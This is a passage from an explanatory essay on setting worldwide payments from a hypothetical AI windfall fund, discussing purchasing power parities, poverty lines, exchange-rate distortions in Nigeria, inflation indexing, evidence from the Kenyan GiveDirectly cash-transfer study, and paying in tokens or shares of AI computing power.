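| The government raises its line to 1,080 shillings | $3.00 | $2.78, poor |

When new price data change a country's PPP, its national poverty line and its households' measured spending in PPP dollars change by the same proportion, so nobody there crosses the line. Raising the national line itself counts more people as poor. New price data can still change the global poverty count, because one line applies to all countries and their PPPs don't all change by the same proportion.

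American consumer prices rose by about 11% between 2017 and 2021, which would raise the $2.15 poverty line to roughly $2.38. The other 62 cents of the new $3.00 line come from the new national lines and from any change in poor countries' PPPs beyond that inflation. The World Bank emphasises the national lines. Several poor countries had improved their household surveys, which then recorded more consumption, and their governments raised their poverty lines to match. The World Bank's estimate of how many people were in extreme poverty in 2022 rose by about 125 million, to 838 million, even though new survey data from India reduced the total.

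The reverse happened in the revision that followed the 2011 round. Chandy and Kharas kept the poverty line at $1.25 and changed only the prices, so the new prices explain the entire fall of more than 600 million in their count of poor people. The fall was so large because the line stayed fixed while measured spending in poor countries rose past it.

### The 2024 round

As of early December 2026, the 2021 results are the latest. The World Bank (2025) planned to publish the 2024 PPPs in the first quarter of 2027, together with revised figures for 2021, estimates for the years between, and PPPs carried forward to 2025 and 2026. It expected the 2024 round to cover more countries than before, including Venezuela, Eritrea, Libya and at least 16 Pacific island economies.

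Funding is the main risk. In December 2024 the World Bank reported that some earlier donors had withdrawn and others had yet to commit. By October 2025 it described "acute resource constraints" that threatened the continuity of the whole programme. CIS-STAT's *March 3-6, 2026, 57th session of the UN Statistical Commission* (2026) reports that the ICP's governing body discussed the round's progress and prospects that month.

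In Africa, the shortage has changed how prices are collected. The African Development Bank's *Overall Status of ICP 2024 Round Implementation in Africa* (2025) reports that this round has no additional resources because the 2021 round used them all. The bank has therefore asked countries for prices of items that appear in both the ICP and their consumer price indices. Items from a country's own index are typical of what its people buy, but fewer of them will have a close match abroad. The bank is filling in the remaining prices by adjusting those from 2023, so part of Africa's 2024 result will have the weaknesses that come with updating older prices.

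The ICP would like to publish PPPs every year. Only Eurostat, the OECD and the Western Asia programme do so now, according to the World Bank's *Annual PPP Production Task Force*.

### What the errors do to a $100 share

The ICP doesn't publish a margin of error with each PPP. The best published estimates are Deaton's standard errors, which Deaton and Aten put at 20–30% for comparisons of India or China with the United States. They are calculated from the remainders in the price equation. If every Indian price were the same fraction of its American price, the remainders and the standard error would be zero. The ratios vary widely from good to good, so a different sample of prices could have given quite a different average.

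This margin reflects real differences between the two countries' prices, the same differences that make the choice of index matter, so collecting more prices would not shrink it the way interviewing more people shrinks the margin in an opinion poll. Some of these differences last for years, as with India's food subsidies, so a change in a PPP over time may be more reliable than its level.

At India's price level of 0.21, $21 in India matches $100 in the United States. The table applies the published figures to that payment.

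| Source of error | Size | Payment in India |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, India against the United States | 20–30% | $17 to $25 at 20%, $15 to $27 at 30% |
| PPPs carried forward from an earlier round | 20% either way "not uncommon" | $17 to $25 |
| The 2005 link between regions | 18–26% too high | $25 to $26 |
| Six years of updating by inflation, Eurostat and OECD countries | 5.7% on average | $20 to $22 |
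| New housing method in 2021, India | Under 1% | About $21 |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would double-count. The fourth row shows what good statistical offices can achieve, which is too optimistic for India.

The range within one standard error of an estimate contains the true value only about two times in three. With a standard error of 25%, the range within two standard errors runs from about $13 to $35. That is very wide for a sum that a contract has to fix to the cent, but even the top of the range is far below $100. Measurement error therefore can't reverse the finding that the equal-purchasing-power rule pays an Indian far less than an American, though it leaves a lot of doubt about how much less.

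When a fund's size is fixed, an error in one country's price level also changes every other country's payment. In the earlier example, four countries share a fund of $207.9 billion. Suppose the link between regions made the price levels of India and Nigeria 20% too high.

| | Correct price levels | India and Nigeria 20% too high |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $293 | $267 |
| Switzerland | $340 | $309 |
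| India | $62 | $67 |
| Nigeria | $47 | $51 |

About $9.5 billion would go to the wrong countries. Each Indian and Nigerian would get 9% too much. That is less than half of the 20% error, because a higher estimated price level for so many people also shrinks the basket that the fund can afford. Equal dollar payments would not have this error.

The 2027 results will probably bring revisions of this sort, and a fund can limit the shock by phasing them in. If the new round showed that India's price level had been 20% too high, the payment matching $100 would fall from $21 to $17.50. Spread over three years, it would fall by about $1.17 a year. But the fund would knowingly pay some people too much and others too little for two more years, so a long phase-in is hard to defend. Phasing in suits a monthly income that people have come to rely on better than a single payment, which the fund could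 delay until it has the new figures.

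## Whose shopping basket to use

Even if the ICP measured every price without error, a fund would still have to choose whose purchases to use when weighting prices. A PPP weights each product's price by the product's share of a country's total spending, so households that spend more have more influence. Economists call such weights plutocratic.

Suppose nine households in a poor country each spend $2 a day, 70% of it on food, and a tenth spends $18 a day, 20% of it on food. Food takes 70% of the budget in nine of the ten homes but only 45% of total spending, and a PPP uses the 45%. Suppose also that food costs half as much there as in the United States, everything else costs a fifth as much, and Americans spend 10% of their money on food. Averaging the two countries' budget shares and using them to weight a geometric mean of the price ratios gives a price level of 0.26. Replacing the 45%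 with the poor households' 70% gives 0.29. The payment that matches $100 in the United States rises from $26 to $29, although no prices have changed.

### GDP, household consumption and public services

Statisticians publish PPPs for several kinds of spending. The example below uses invented figures for a poor country and averages its shares with those of the United States.

| Kind of spending | Share of GDP | Price relative to the United States |
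|---|---|---|
| What households buy | 60% | 0.30 |
| Schooling and health care that the government pays for | 10% | 0.12 |
| Machinery, buildings and general government | 30% | 0.50 |

| PPP | What it covers | Price level | Payment matching $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | The first row | 0.30 | $30 |
| Actual individual consumption | The first two rows | 0.26 | $26 |
| GDP | All three rows | 0.32 | $32 |

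The PPP for GDP is the easiest to find, but it covers machinery and buildings that recipients don't buy. It can be higher or lower than the PPP for household consumption, depending on whether expensive imported machinery outweighs cheap construction and low government pay. The gap between GDP and what people consume is greatest in some very rich countries. According to the World Bank's *New International Comparison Program data sheds light on global economy*, individual consumption per person there can be a third of GDP per person or less, because GDP also counts investment, natural resources and the output of workers who live abroad.

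Actual individual consumption adds the services that governments provide to individuals to what households spend themselves. The World Bank prefers it for comparing living standards, with good reason. If one country's residents pay for their doctors and another's get them free, household spending alone makes the second country look poorer than it is. But the measure is flawed for setting a cash payment. In the example, low pay for public nurses cuts the payment from $30 to $26 without lowering the price of anything the recipient buys.

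PPPs for household consumption are therefore the best of the three for setting cash payments, but they include some items from the national accounts that households are never billed for, such as the rent that homeowners would pay if they were tenants and part of the profits of banks and insurers.

### Prices weighted for the poor

In *Purchasing Power Parity Exchange Rates for the Global Poor*, Deaton and Dupriez (2011) replaced the plutocratic weights with weights based on the budgets of people at the global poverty line. They combined ICP prices for 102 consumption categories with household surveys from 62 poor countries, home to 83% of the population covered by the World Bank's poverty count.

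The calculation is circular because finding the households at the poverty line requires a PPP to convert the line into local money, and the PPP depends on what those households buy. Deaton and Dupriez started with approximate PPPs, found the households near the line, recalculated the PPPs from their budgets, and repeated this until the PPPs stopped changing. In Indonesia, the narrowest band around the line still contained 1,916 households.

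They found that the new weights made little difference. The table converts some of their 2005 results into payments that match $10 in India. Both columns use the same surveys and the Fisher formula.

| | Weights from all spending | Weights from households at the poverty line |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | $10.71 | $10.79 |
| Bangladesh | $10.77 | $10.40 |
| Indonesia | $11.84 | $11.60 |
| Vietnam | $10.58 | $9.86 |

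What poor people buy differs from the average in much the same way in each of these countries. If food is relatively expensive in both India and Bangladesh, giving it more weight raises both PPPs and leaves the ratio between them almost unchanged. The choice of formula created more uncertainty, with standard errors of 8–10%, whereas errors from survey size were mostly well under 1%.

This is less reassuring for a worldwide fund than for a poverty count. Deaton and Dupriez left rich countries out because no American household lives on about a dollar a day, and they argued that comparisons with the United States need play no part in measuring global poverty. A fund that pays both Americans and Indians has to make that comparison. As a side calculation, they compared poor households' budgets with the average American's. At the 2005 exchange rate of about 44 rupees to the dollar, matching a $100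 payment in the United States took $35 in India on the official PPP, $37 or $39 on the two formulas they favoured, and $31 on a third they advised against.

Deaton and Dupriez changed the weights but kept the ICP's national average prices. A family that buys oil by the cupful from a street stall may pay a different price per litre from the one collectors recorded. The Asian Development Bank has experimented with collecting prices in shops poor people are thought to use, but Deaton and Dupriez point out that it relied on experts to choose the shops and goods.

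### Whether general PPPs mislead about the poor

In *How Not to Count the Poor*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge and the economist Sanjay Reddy reject the approach itself. They call the World Bank's poverty line arbitrary and its measure of equal purchasing power "misleading and inaccurate". They argue that poor households spend nearly everything on food and other necessities, which are cheaper in poor countries but typically not by as much as a general PPP implies.

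In the example at the start of this section, the general price level was 0.26 but food cost half the American price. The $26 payment buys food that would cost $52 in the United States, or other goods that would cost $130. Someone who needs food therefore gets about half of what the fund promised her. Pogge and Reddy proposed describing a set of basic needs in general terms, allowing for different ways of meeting them, and working out what it costs to meet those needs in each country.

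Martin Ravallion, who helped to create the World Bank's poverty line, replied that measuring poverty requires the same measure of real income for everyone. There are many ways to get 2,100 calories a day, and people switch to cheaper foods when prices change, so a fixed basket can cost more than poor people pay. Pogge and Reddy's side answered that this objection doesn't matter as long as statisticians look for the cheapest way of meeting the need in each place.

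*A Consistent Measure of Real Poverty*, a reply to Ravallion, also compares the World Bank's poverty line with the cost of food in the United States. The American government's minimal food plan cost at least $80.40 per person a month in 1999, or $2.64 a day, while the World Bank's line was then $1.08 a day in 1993 prices. An income at the line would leave an American hungry, yet the sum that PPPs treat as equivalent would be enough for someone elsewhere to count as not poor. The comparison is a strong objection to the level of the line but weaker evidence about PPPs, since the line may also have been too low to live on in poor countries.

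### Costing basic needs

The economic historian Robert Allen (2017), in *Absolute Poverty*, put the proposal into practice for 20 countries. He used linear programming, a method for finding the lowest cost that meets a set of conditions, to find the cheapest adequate diet at local prices. The diet had to provide 2,100 calories a day, 50 grams of protein, 34 grams of fat and enough of several vitamins and minerals to prevent diseases such as scurvy and anaemia. The nutrient requirements matter because, when the only condition was 1,700 calories, the cheapest diet in eight countries was about a cup of vegetable oil a day.

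Allen added three square metres of housing per person, soap, and enough clothing, fuel and light for the local climate. He estimated that a person in St Petersburg needs about 12 million British thermal units of fuel a year, compared with 1.6 million in Mumbai, where people need fuel only for cooking.

Basic needs cost $3.72 a day in the United States. The American Economic Association's *Reconsidering the poverty line* (2017) reports averages of $2.63 for developing countries and $3.96 for richer OECD members, when the World Bank's poverty line was $1.90. These figures are in purchasing power parity (PPP) dollars, so they would be the same everywhere if general PPPs tracked the cost of basic needs.

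The result would reduce payments to poor countries, although Pogge and Reddy's argument suggests it would help them. If $3.72 in the United States matches $2.63 in a developing country, a fund that lets everyone cover the same number of days of basic needs should pay the developing country 29% less than household-consumption PPPs imply. At a price level of 0.30, the payment would be $21 instead of $30.

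Rent explains the reversal. Allen found, as Pogge and Reddy would expect, that food costs more in poor countries than in rich ones when measured in PPP dollars. But renting three square metres in New York cost $1.76 a day, nearly half of the American total, while rent was only 5–10% of the total in developing countries. Without rent, the American figure falls to $1.96 and the developing-country average to about $2.43, and the payment rises to about $37. The choice to include rent therefore changes the payment more than any reweighting Deaton and Dupriez tried. Allen's American rents also come from big cities, so the $21 is probably too low if the comparison is with the whole country.

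Michail Moatsos extended the method to most of the world, using prices that the International Labour Organization collected until 2008 and inflation data after that. In *Global extreme poverty*, Moatsos reports poverty lines for 2018 of between $1 and $7 a day in PPP dollars, including about $1.90 in India and Mexico and $3.50 in Turkey. A PPP dollar is meant to buy the same amount in Mexico as in Turkey, but on these figures a Turkish recipient would need 84% more PPP dollars to cover the same needs.

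Ravallion called Allen's approach a "step backwards". He objected that a cheap, nutritious diet of foods that people rarely eat may be as unacceptable in a poor country as in a rich one. Allen's formula chooses millet and sorghum as the main grains in India, where many people prefer rice and wheat. Allen answered that his diets almost always cost more than the World Bank's poverty line, so they can hardly be too austere. He also cited research on migrants within India, which found that keeping to familiar foods raised the cost of calories by only about 5%.

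The data are a more serious problem. Using basic-needs lines, Moatsos puts global extreme poverty in 1980 at between 30% and 40%. An article he wrote with Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan, republished by Naked Capitalism as *Has Extreme Poverty Really Plunged Since the 1980s?* (2025), also uses basic-needs lines but gives 23% for the same year. A commission that advised the World Bank in 2016 recommended basic-needs lines as a complement to the existing line, but the Bank accepted only some of the commission's recommendations (The India Forum, 2025).

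The UN's annual report on food security already includes a related measure, the cost of a healthy diet. The report combines ICP prices with household surveys to estimate how many people can't afford one. Its 2025 edition put the worldwide average cost at $4.46 a day in PPP dollars, well above the World Bank's $3.00 poverty line, which is meant to cover all basic needs.

Household-consumption PPPs are still the better choice for a fund that promises equal purchasing power. They are published regularly and cover almost every country, and most recipients in rich and middle-income countries spend money on much more than basic needs. Basic-needs costs suit a fund that promises everyone enough to live on, because that promise is about specific goods.

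### City and village

All these measures give each country one price level, although prices vary within countries. In 2005, the ICP collected only urban prices in China and most of Latin America, and too many of its Indian prices came from towns. Deaton and Dupriez corrected for this using the ratio between each country's official rural and urban poverty lines, though they called this a big assumption.

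Suppose 60% of a country's people live in villages, where the price level is 0.30, and the rest live in cities, where it is 0.40. The table shows the payment that matches $100 in the United States and what that payment buys, valued at American prices.

| Price level that the fund uses | Payment in a village | Payment in a city | What it buys in a village | What it buys in a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
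| City prices only, 0.40 | $40 | $40 | $133 | $100 |
| National average, 0.34 | $34 | $34 | $113 | $85 |
| Separate prices | $30 | $40 | $100 | $100 |

Using city prices for everyone overpays the country by almost 18%, and all of the excess goes to villagers. Using separate city and village prices would remove this error, but it would send the smallest payments to villages, which are usually poorer, and give people a reason to claim a city address. The World Bank has used separate urban and rural poverty lines for China, India and Indonesia, so the statistics are feasible for a few large countries. Allen notes that for other countries the ICP reports one national price per item.

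Remote places can also be more expensive than cities, as in Alaska. The state's oil dividend, $1,000 in 2025, is the same for eligible residents of Anchorage and of villages supplied by plane or barge. In 2008 the consultancy McDowell Group estimated for the state that living costs in the Arctic region and around Bethel were nearly 50% higher than in Anchorage. With a gap that size, $1,000 in one of those villages buys about as much as $670 in Anchorage.

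If a tenth of Alaskans lived where prices were 50% higher, equalising the purchasing power of a dividend averaging $1,000 would give them $1,429 each and everyone else $952. Many of the state's expensive villages are poor, so this adjustment would favour poorer people, unlike the one between Nigeria and Switzerland. Alaska doesn't adjust its dividend for local prices, but it does pay its own employees supplements for working in expensive places. Van Parijs and Vanderborght make the same distinction, adjusting their Euro-dividend for prices but not their carbon payment.

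### AI services in the basket

AI services add a new kind of price to the basket, but the weights from the 2021 ICP round include no spending on AI subscriptions because the round took place before ChatGPT existed. The World Bank has since set up a task force to update the ICP's spending categories.

Some AI services have one world price, like the $20-a-month subscriptions in the earlier examples, and developers who build on the models generally pay the same dollar rates in any country. Other prices vary by country. OpenAI launched a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, about $4.50, and brought it to the United States the following January at $8. The Indian price is 56% of the American one, well above India's general price level, which is 21% of the American level. When a local nurse or teacher uses an AI tool, most of the price of the care or lesson is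 still a local wage.

The table shows how such prices would change the payment in India that matches $100 in the United States, if other prices in India stay at 0.21. It uses the same averaging formula as the food example.

| Share of spending on AI, average of the two countries | One world price | 56% of the American price | Same price level as everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $23 | $22 | $21 |
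| 20% | $29 | $26 | $21 |

AI prices would have little effect on the payments unless households spent a large part of their budgets on AI. Free services would have no effect, because the index weights each service by what households spend on it. A government that gave every pupil an AI tutor would change actual individual consumption but not the household index.

The subscription has a small weight in the average basket, but it is expensive for the poorest. At $20 a month it costs $0.66 a day, or about $3.13 in PPP dollars at India's price level, which is more than the World Bank's poverty line for all of a person's needs. A fund that wants every recipient to be able to afford an AI service should therefore add the service's local price to each payment, because adjusting payments by a general price index will not cover it.

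## Exchange rates, timing and form of payment

The value of a share may change before the recipient spends it, even if the fund calculated it exactly. People in Lagos spend naira, often months after the fund has set their share in dollars. In the meantime, a bank may convert the money at a poor rate, inflation may reduce what it buys, and the payments themselves may push up local prices. If the share is a token or access to AI, its value also depends on who receives it.

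### Official and parallel exchange rates

Some currencies have more than one exchange rate. If a government holds the official price of a dollar below what buyers would pay, banks run short of dollars. People who can't buy dollars from a bank turn to an unofficial market, called the parallel market, where a dollar costs more. The parallel premium is the percentage by which the unofficial price exceeds the official one.

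Nigeria's parallel-market premium reached 80% in November 2022 and was about 60% in June 2023, according to World Bank findings reported by Prime9ja (2023). The central bank had restricted purchases of dollars to keep their official price down, while oil exports were bringing in fewer dollars. In June 2023 it told banks to remove the cap on their naira exchange rate, allAfrica reported. The official and parallel rates converged, but dollars remained scarce on the official market and the gap soon reopened.

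The official rate before the reform was about 460 naira to the dollar, so a 60% premium puts the parallel rate at about 736.

| | Official rate | Parallel rate | $100 at the official rate | $100 at the parallel rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early June 2023 | 460 | 736 | 46,000 naira | 73,600 naira |
| December 2023 | 780 | 1,050 | 78,000 naira | 105,000 naira |

The second row is approximate. It adjusts the June rates for the naira's fall, which the World Bank's *Turning the Corner* (2023) put at about 41% on the official market and 30% on the parallel market.

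Before the reform, a Nigerian whose bank converted a $100 payment at the official rate received naira worth $62.50 on the parallel market. By December, the same payment got her naira worth about $74. Under an equal-dollar rule based only on what leaves the fund, both payments would count as $100.

The missing money goes to whoever gets the dollars at the official price. A bank that pays out 46,000 naira for $100 can sell the dollars to a trader for 73,600. This is called round-tripping, and Prime Business Africa's *Will Tinubu’s Foreign Exchange Policy Reform End Black Market Activities?* names bankers and traders among those who did it. If the central bank takes the dollars, the gain goes to the importers it chooses to supply. In the four-country example, Nigeria received $24 billion under the equal-dollar split. At a 60% premium, about $9 billion of that would have gone to people who could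 get dollars at the official rate.

Prime Business Africa adds that the World Bank had the same worry about its own funds for Nigeria, which yielded fewer naira through the official channel. BusinessDay reported that the controls pushed remittances onto the parallel market, where families avoided the problem. A fund set up by contract or treaty can hardly send billions of dollars through unlicensed dealers. It could pay into dollar accounts that recipients control, or refuse to start payments in a country until the government agrees to a conversion rate close to what people actually pay.

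The equal-purchasing-power rule avoids much of this if the fund sets payments in local money. Let g be the value of the basket at American prices. The payment in dollars is g times the price level, and the price level is the PPP divided by the exchange rate. Converting the payment back into naira multiplies it by the exchange rate again, so the rate cancels out:

payment in naira = g × PPP

Suppose the PPP is 180 naira to the dollar and g is $100. The recipient should get 18,000 naira, and she will at either exchange rate, as long as the fund calculates the dollar payment at the same rate used to convert it. If the fund calculates with the parallel rate and the bank converts at the official one, she gets 11,250 naira. If the fund calculates with the official rate and she changes the dollars on the parallel market, she gets 28,800. A clause that fixes the payment in naira prevents both errors.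 The exchange rate then affects only how many dollars the fund spends, $24 at the parallel rate or $39 at the official one.

### What the Atlas method smooths

A fund still needs exchange rates to compare national incomes in dollars, for example to decide which countries are poor enough to receive more. A sudden fall in a currency can make a country look much poorer even if its residents produce as much as before. The World Bank reduces these swings with its Atlas method, which converts GNI per capita at an average of three years' exchange rates.

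The method first adjusts the two older rates for inflation. If prices in a country have risen 36% more than international prices since a given year, the method raises that year's rate by 36%, because a currency that loses value at home usually loses value abroad too. International inflation here is a weighted average for China, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the euro area. The World Bank's own example has a currency falling from 3 to 5 units per dollar:

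| | Market rate | Local inflation since then, relative to international | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 3 | 1.36 | 4.09 |
| Last year | 4 | 1.15 | 4.58 |
| This year | 5 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Average | 4 | | 4.56 |

Average income in this country is 10,000 units of local currency, which converts to $2,000 at this year's exchange rate, $2,500 at the plain three-year average rate and $2,194 under the Atlas method. The Atlas method's inflation adjustment removes most of the delay that averaging would otherwise cause.

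Smoothing stops a country from moving in and out of eligibility because of one bad year for its currency, but it also delays recognition of a lasting fall. If a currency trades at 460 to the dollar for two years, then falls to 780 without extra inflation, the Atlas rate is 567, which makes the country look 38% richer than it does at the current rate. The full fall appears only two years later, so people who have just become poorer in dollars would wait that long for a larger share.

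The World Bank departs from the formula when official rates are misleading. If a country has several rates, the Bank averages them, weighted by the amount of foreign currency exchanged at each. It can also replace an unrepresentative official rate with an estimate, for example when the rate has moved over 30% more or less than relative inflation over three years. It decides case by case, so a fund that adopts Atlas figures also adopts those judgements. The UN Statistics Division (2026) calculates its price-adjusted rates differently, starting from a year with a realistic dollar income and adjusting for relative inflation from there. The result depends heavily on which year is chosen as realistic.

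Neither method replaces PPPs. Atlas figures follow market rates, and for poor countries they still differ greatly from PPP figures, according to ReStore, a British teaching resource on research methods. A fund also should not use an Atlas rate to convert actual payments. In the World Bank's example, $100 converts to 456 units of local currency at the Atlas rate of 4.56, while a bank would give 500.

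### Inflation before the money arrives

Even a correct conversion goes out of date if the fund calculates shares in January and pays them in December. Over part of 2023, South Sudan's currency lost 33% of its value, Burundi's 27% and Kenya's 16%, according to World Bank figures that allAfrica listed.

Suppose a fund sets a Nigerian's share at $50, or 23,000 naira at 460 to the dollar, and pays it a year later. Over that year, prices rise by 30% in Nigeria and 3% in the United States. The table shows how much the payment buys in Nigeria compared with the day of the calculation, first if the naira falls to 780 to the dollar and then if the government holds it at 460.

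| Share set as | Naira falls to 780 | Naira held at 460 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 130% | 77% |
| $50, raised with American prices | 134% | 79% |
| 23,000 naira | 77% | 77% |
| 23,000 naira, raised with Nigerian prices | 100% | 100% |

A fixed sum in naira loses 23% of its purchasing power in either case. A fixed sum in dollars gains purchasing power when the naira falls faster than Nigerian prices rise, and loses it when the government keeps the naira artificially strong. Adjusting the dollar sum for American inflation barely helps, because the recipient buys goods at Nigerian prices.

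Indexing to Nigerian prices keeps the recipient's share constant and moves the exchange-rate risk to the fund. The fund would pay 29,900 naira, which costs $38 if the naira has fallen and $65 if it hasn't. A fund of fixed size has to make up the difference by paying everyone else slightly less or holding a reserve.

This kind of indexing relies on honestly reported inflation figures. WID.world, a research database on inequality, uses alternative sources where critics have seriously questioned the official statistics, as it does for Argentina and China. A windfall fund would give governments a new reason to overstate inflation, since higher reported inflation would bring their citizens more money. The clause could name a second price source, such as an independent index, and apply the lower figure when the two differ by more than a set amount.

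Setting the payment in a basket of currencies partly protects recipients against a fall in the dollar. If half the basket is dollars and half is other currencies, a 10% rise in the other currencies against the dollar raises the payment's dollar value by 5%, which helps people who buy imports from Europe or China. But the basket does not track the price of rent or food in Lagos, so it suits an equal-dollar rule better than an equal-purchasing-power one.

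The simplest protection against inflation is to pay sooner. At 30% inflation, each month of delay reduces the real value of a fixed sum in naira by about 2%. A fund that updates its PPPs with the latest monthly inflation figures and pays within a month needs much less protection than one that pays a year in arrears.

### When the payments themselves move prices

The indexing example took local inflation as given, but a large enough dividend could cause some of it. The best evidence on how large it would have to be comes from an experiment in rural Kenya, described in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022). Between 2014 and 2017, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in Siaya County. (Paul Niehaus, one of the researchers, co-founded the charity.) The money came in three payments over eight months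 through M-Pesa, a mobile money service, and equalled 75% of such a household's annual spending.

The study was designed to measure how large cash transfers affect a local economy, including neighbours and shops as well as recipients, by comparing areas that received more money with areas that received less. In a randomly chosen set of village groups, GiveDirectly paid eligible households in two-thirds of the villages, and in the remaining groups it paid them in one-third. Eligible households were those with thatched roofs, about a third of the total, and all of them in a chosen village received the money. At the peak, the transfers in treated villages were worth about 16% of a year's local output.

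Prices rose by an estimated 0.1% on average, with an upper bound of about 0.2%, based on more than 320,000 price quotes for 70 products. Even in the month with the largest transfers, the estimated rise was 0.4%. Prices rose slightly more in remote markets, but still by well under 1%.

Output rose instead. Eighteen months after the transfers began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than similar households elsewhere, mainly because they earned more in wages. Each dollar transferred raised local output by an estimated $2.50. The standard error is about $1.40, so there is much stronger evidence that output rose than that it rose by exactly this amount.

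Egger and colleagues suggest that local businesses had spare capacity, though they describe this explanation as speculative. The average non-farm business served only 1.9 customers an hour, and most had a single worker. A miller who spends much of the day waiting for grain can serve more people without raising prices.

The paper cites less reassuring results from elsewhere. A study in Mexico found that cash transfers raised prices slightly, and by more in remote villages. Another, in the Philippines, found that transfers raised the price of protein-rich foods by 5–7%.

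A worldwide dividend would also be more likely to raise prices than the transfers in the Kenyan experiment. Those transfers were a one-off, whereas a yearly dividend would keep raising demand after businesses had used up their spare capacity. They were also worth less than 0.1% of Kenya's national output, so they had no noticeable effect on the exchange rate or the central bank's decisions. The researchers considered this an advantage because it let them study local effects in isolation, but their results therefore can't show what happens when a whole country receives the money.

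In the four-country example, the $100 payment is about 6% of Nigeria's output per person, so dollars worth about 6% of national output would arrive, and most recipients would want naira. If the dollars are sold on the currency market, the naira rises. If the central bank buys them with newly created naira, the exchange rate stays the same, but people have more money to spend and prices rise. With a PPP of 125 naira to the dollar and a market rate of 780, the price level is 0.16. A 5% rise in either local prices or the naira takes it to 0.168.

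The standard explanation attributes expensive services to productive export industries. A windfall would make services more expensive without any gain in productivity, and it would hurt exporters, who would pay higher wages and rents while world prices for their goods stayed the same. Economists call this Dutch disease, after the decline of Dutch manufacturing when the Netherlands began exporting natural gas.

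The evidence on whether foreign aid strengthens currencies and hurts exporters is mixed. Raghuram Rajan and Arvind Subramanian found in 2011 that export industries grew more slowly than others in countries that received more aid, and gave some evidence that a stronger currency was the reason. An earlier IMF study of aid surges in five African countries, led by Andrew Berg, found little sign of stronger currencies, partly because central banks held on to many of the dollars. Keeping dollars in reserve protects exporters, but those dollars don't buy anything for the people the aid was meant to help. Central banks would have less room to hold back dollars from an AI dividend, because it would go straight to households, who would spend it.

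Dollars that recipients spend on imports such as phones or fuel leave the country again and put little pressure on local prices. In Siaya, at most about a fifth of spending went on goods from outside the study area. The share should be higher for a whole country that imports much of its fuel and machinery, but nobody has tested this with a national dividend.

Because the payment also affects prices, the price level in the formula now depends on the payment. Suppose a fund promises every person a basket of goods that costs $1,000 at American prices and $160 in Nigeria, or 10% of Nigeria's output per person. The table assumes that a dividend worth 1% of national output raises the price level by either 0.5% or 1%. These figures are invented and leave out any growth in output.

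| | No effect on prices | 0.5% for each 1% of output | 1% for each 1% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment that buys the promised basket | $160 | $168 | $178 |
| What a fixed $160 buys at US prices | $1,000 | $952 | $909 |

The equal-purchasing-power rule compensates Nigerians for the price rise that their own dividend caused. The higher payment raises prices further, but by less each round, so the payments settle at the figures in the first row. If the fund is fixed in size, the extra money comes from recipients in other countries. Under the equal-dollar rule, Nigerians bear the loss of purchasing power themselves. They would still gain from the dividend under either rule, and the main losers would be exporters and anyone left out of the payments, such as children under an adults-only rule.

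A fund can reduce these effects by starting with small payments and raising them over several years, which gives farms and workshops time to expand. Spreading payments over the year would also help the currency market absorb the dollars.

### Tokens

A fund could avoid banks by paying in something other than money. The largest attempt so far is World (formerly Worldcoin), a cryptocurrency project that OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman helped start. People prove that they are unique humans, usually by having a device called an Orb scan their irises, and receive a grant of the project's token, WLD. At the launch in July 2023, the grant was 25 tokens for each verified person outside the United States.

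Twenty-five tokens are the same share for everyone, but what they are worth depends on the day:

| | Price of one token | Value of 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Launch day, July 2023 | $2.76 | $69 |
| Highest price | Nearly $12 | Nearly $300 |
| April 2026 | $0.28 | $7 |
| 24 October 2026 | $0.47 | $12 |

The launch price comes from Fortune (2023), the April price from Bashir's *Worldcoin Slashes Token Unlocks by Nearly Half, Will It Impact Price?* (2026), and the October price from EconoTimes' *Worldcoin (WLD) Slides 13.44% to $0.4669 in Latest Snapshot*. The EconoTimes article also shows that the token had lost about a fifth of its value in four days. The size of the grant has changed too. In Brazil it was worth about $122 in December 2024, and recipients could withdraw it in reais, according to Bloomberg Línea's *How Much Is Your Iris Worth?* (2024).

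By Blockworks' calculation in *World's killer consumer app might be UBI*, 12 million people had received grants averaging about 50 tokens each. Those 50 tokens were worth $50 when the article appeared and would have been worth about $600 at the highest price. Valued when people received them, all the grants together came to $1.61 billion, or about $134 per person. Recipients who needed cash at once had to accept that day's price, while better-off recipients could wait, though the price could fall as well as rise.

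A windfall fund that wanted to pay in tokens could instead set each grant in dollars and send as many tokens as that sum buys on the day of payment, using the tokens only to deliver the grant.

Governments can also block payment in tokens. Kenya suspended the World project in 2023, as The Conversation reported, and Brazil's data protection authority has upheld its ban on paying people for iris scans, according to the OECD's *Brazil Maintains Ban on Iris Scan Payments Amid AI Privacy Concerns* (2025). The authority was concerned about privacy and whether vulnerable people were freely consenting. Distance also excludes people, since World had 3,828 iris-scanning Orbs in 510 locations at the end of 2024. A scheme that promises a share to everyone needs a second way to claim it, for people who live far from a device or whose government forbids the first method.

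### Shares of AI computing power

On the All-In podcast, Altman also wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income, with everyone getting a slice of the computing power behind a future model, GPT-7. According to the transcript in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, people could use their slice, resell it or donate it to cancer research. TechSpot noted that he gave no further detail.

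What such a share is worth depends on whether the recipient can resell it. Suppose a year's share sells for $240 on a world market. A designer in Zurich would have bought it anyway, a student in Lagos would pay at most $60 for it, and a farmer with no phone could not use it.

| | If people can resell | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Designer in Zurich | $240 | $240 |
| Student in Lagos | $240 | $60 |
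| Farmer without a phone | $240, if someone sells it for her | $0 |

If everyone can sell at the world price, a slice of compute is the same as a $240 payment and raises the same questions about equal dollars and equal purchasing power. Selling fees and the exchange rate on the proceeds would reduce what the recipient gets, as with any other transfer. If people can sell only within their own country, the slice is worth the local price, which can be much lower, as with OpenAI's cheaper plan in India.

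If people can't resell an AI allowance, its value to each person depends on what they need in order to use it. They need electricity, a device and an internet connection, and someone has to pay for these. In the Kenyan experiment, households without a mobile phone could buy one from GiveDirectly, which deducted the cost from their transfer. An allowance can also cover less in some languages, because usage limits often count the fragments into which a model splits text, and many languages need more fragments than English for the same message. If a language needs twice as many, the same allowance covers half as much.

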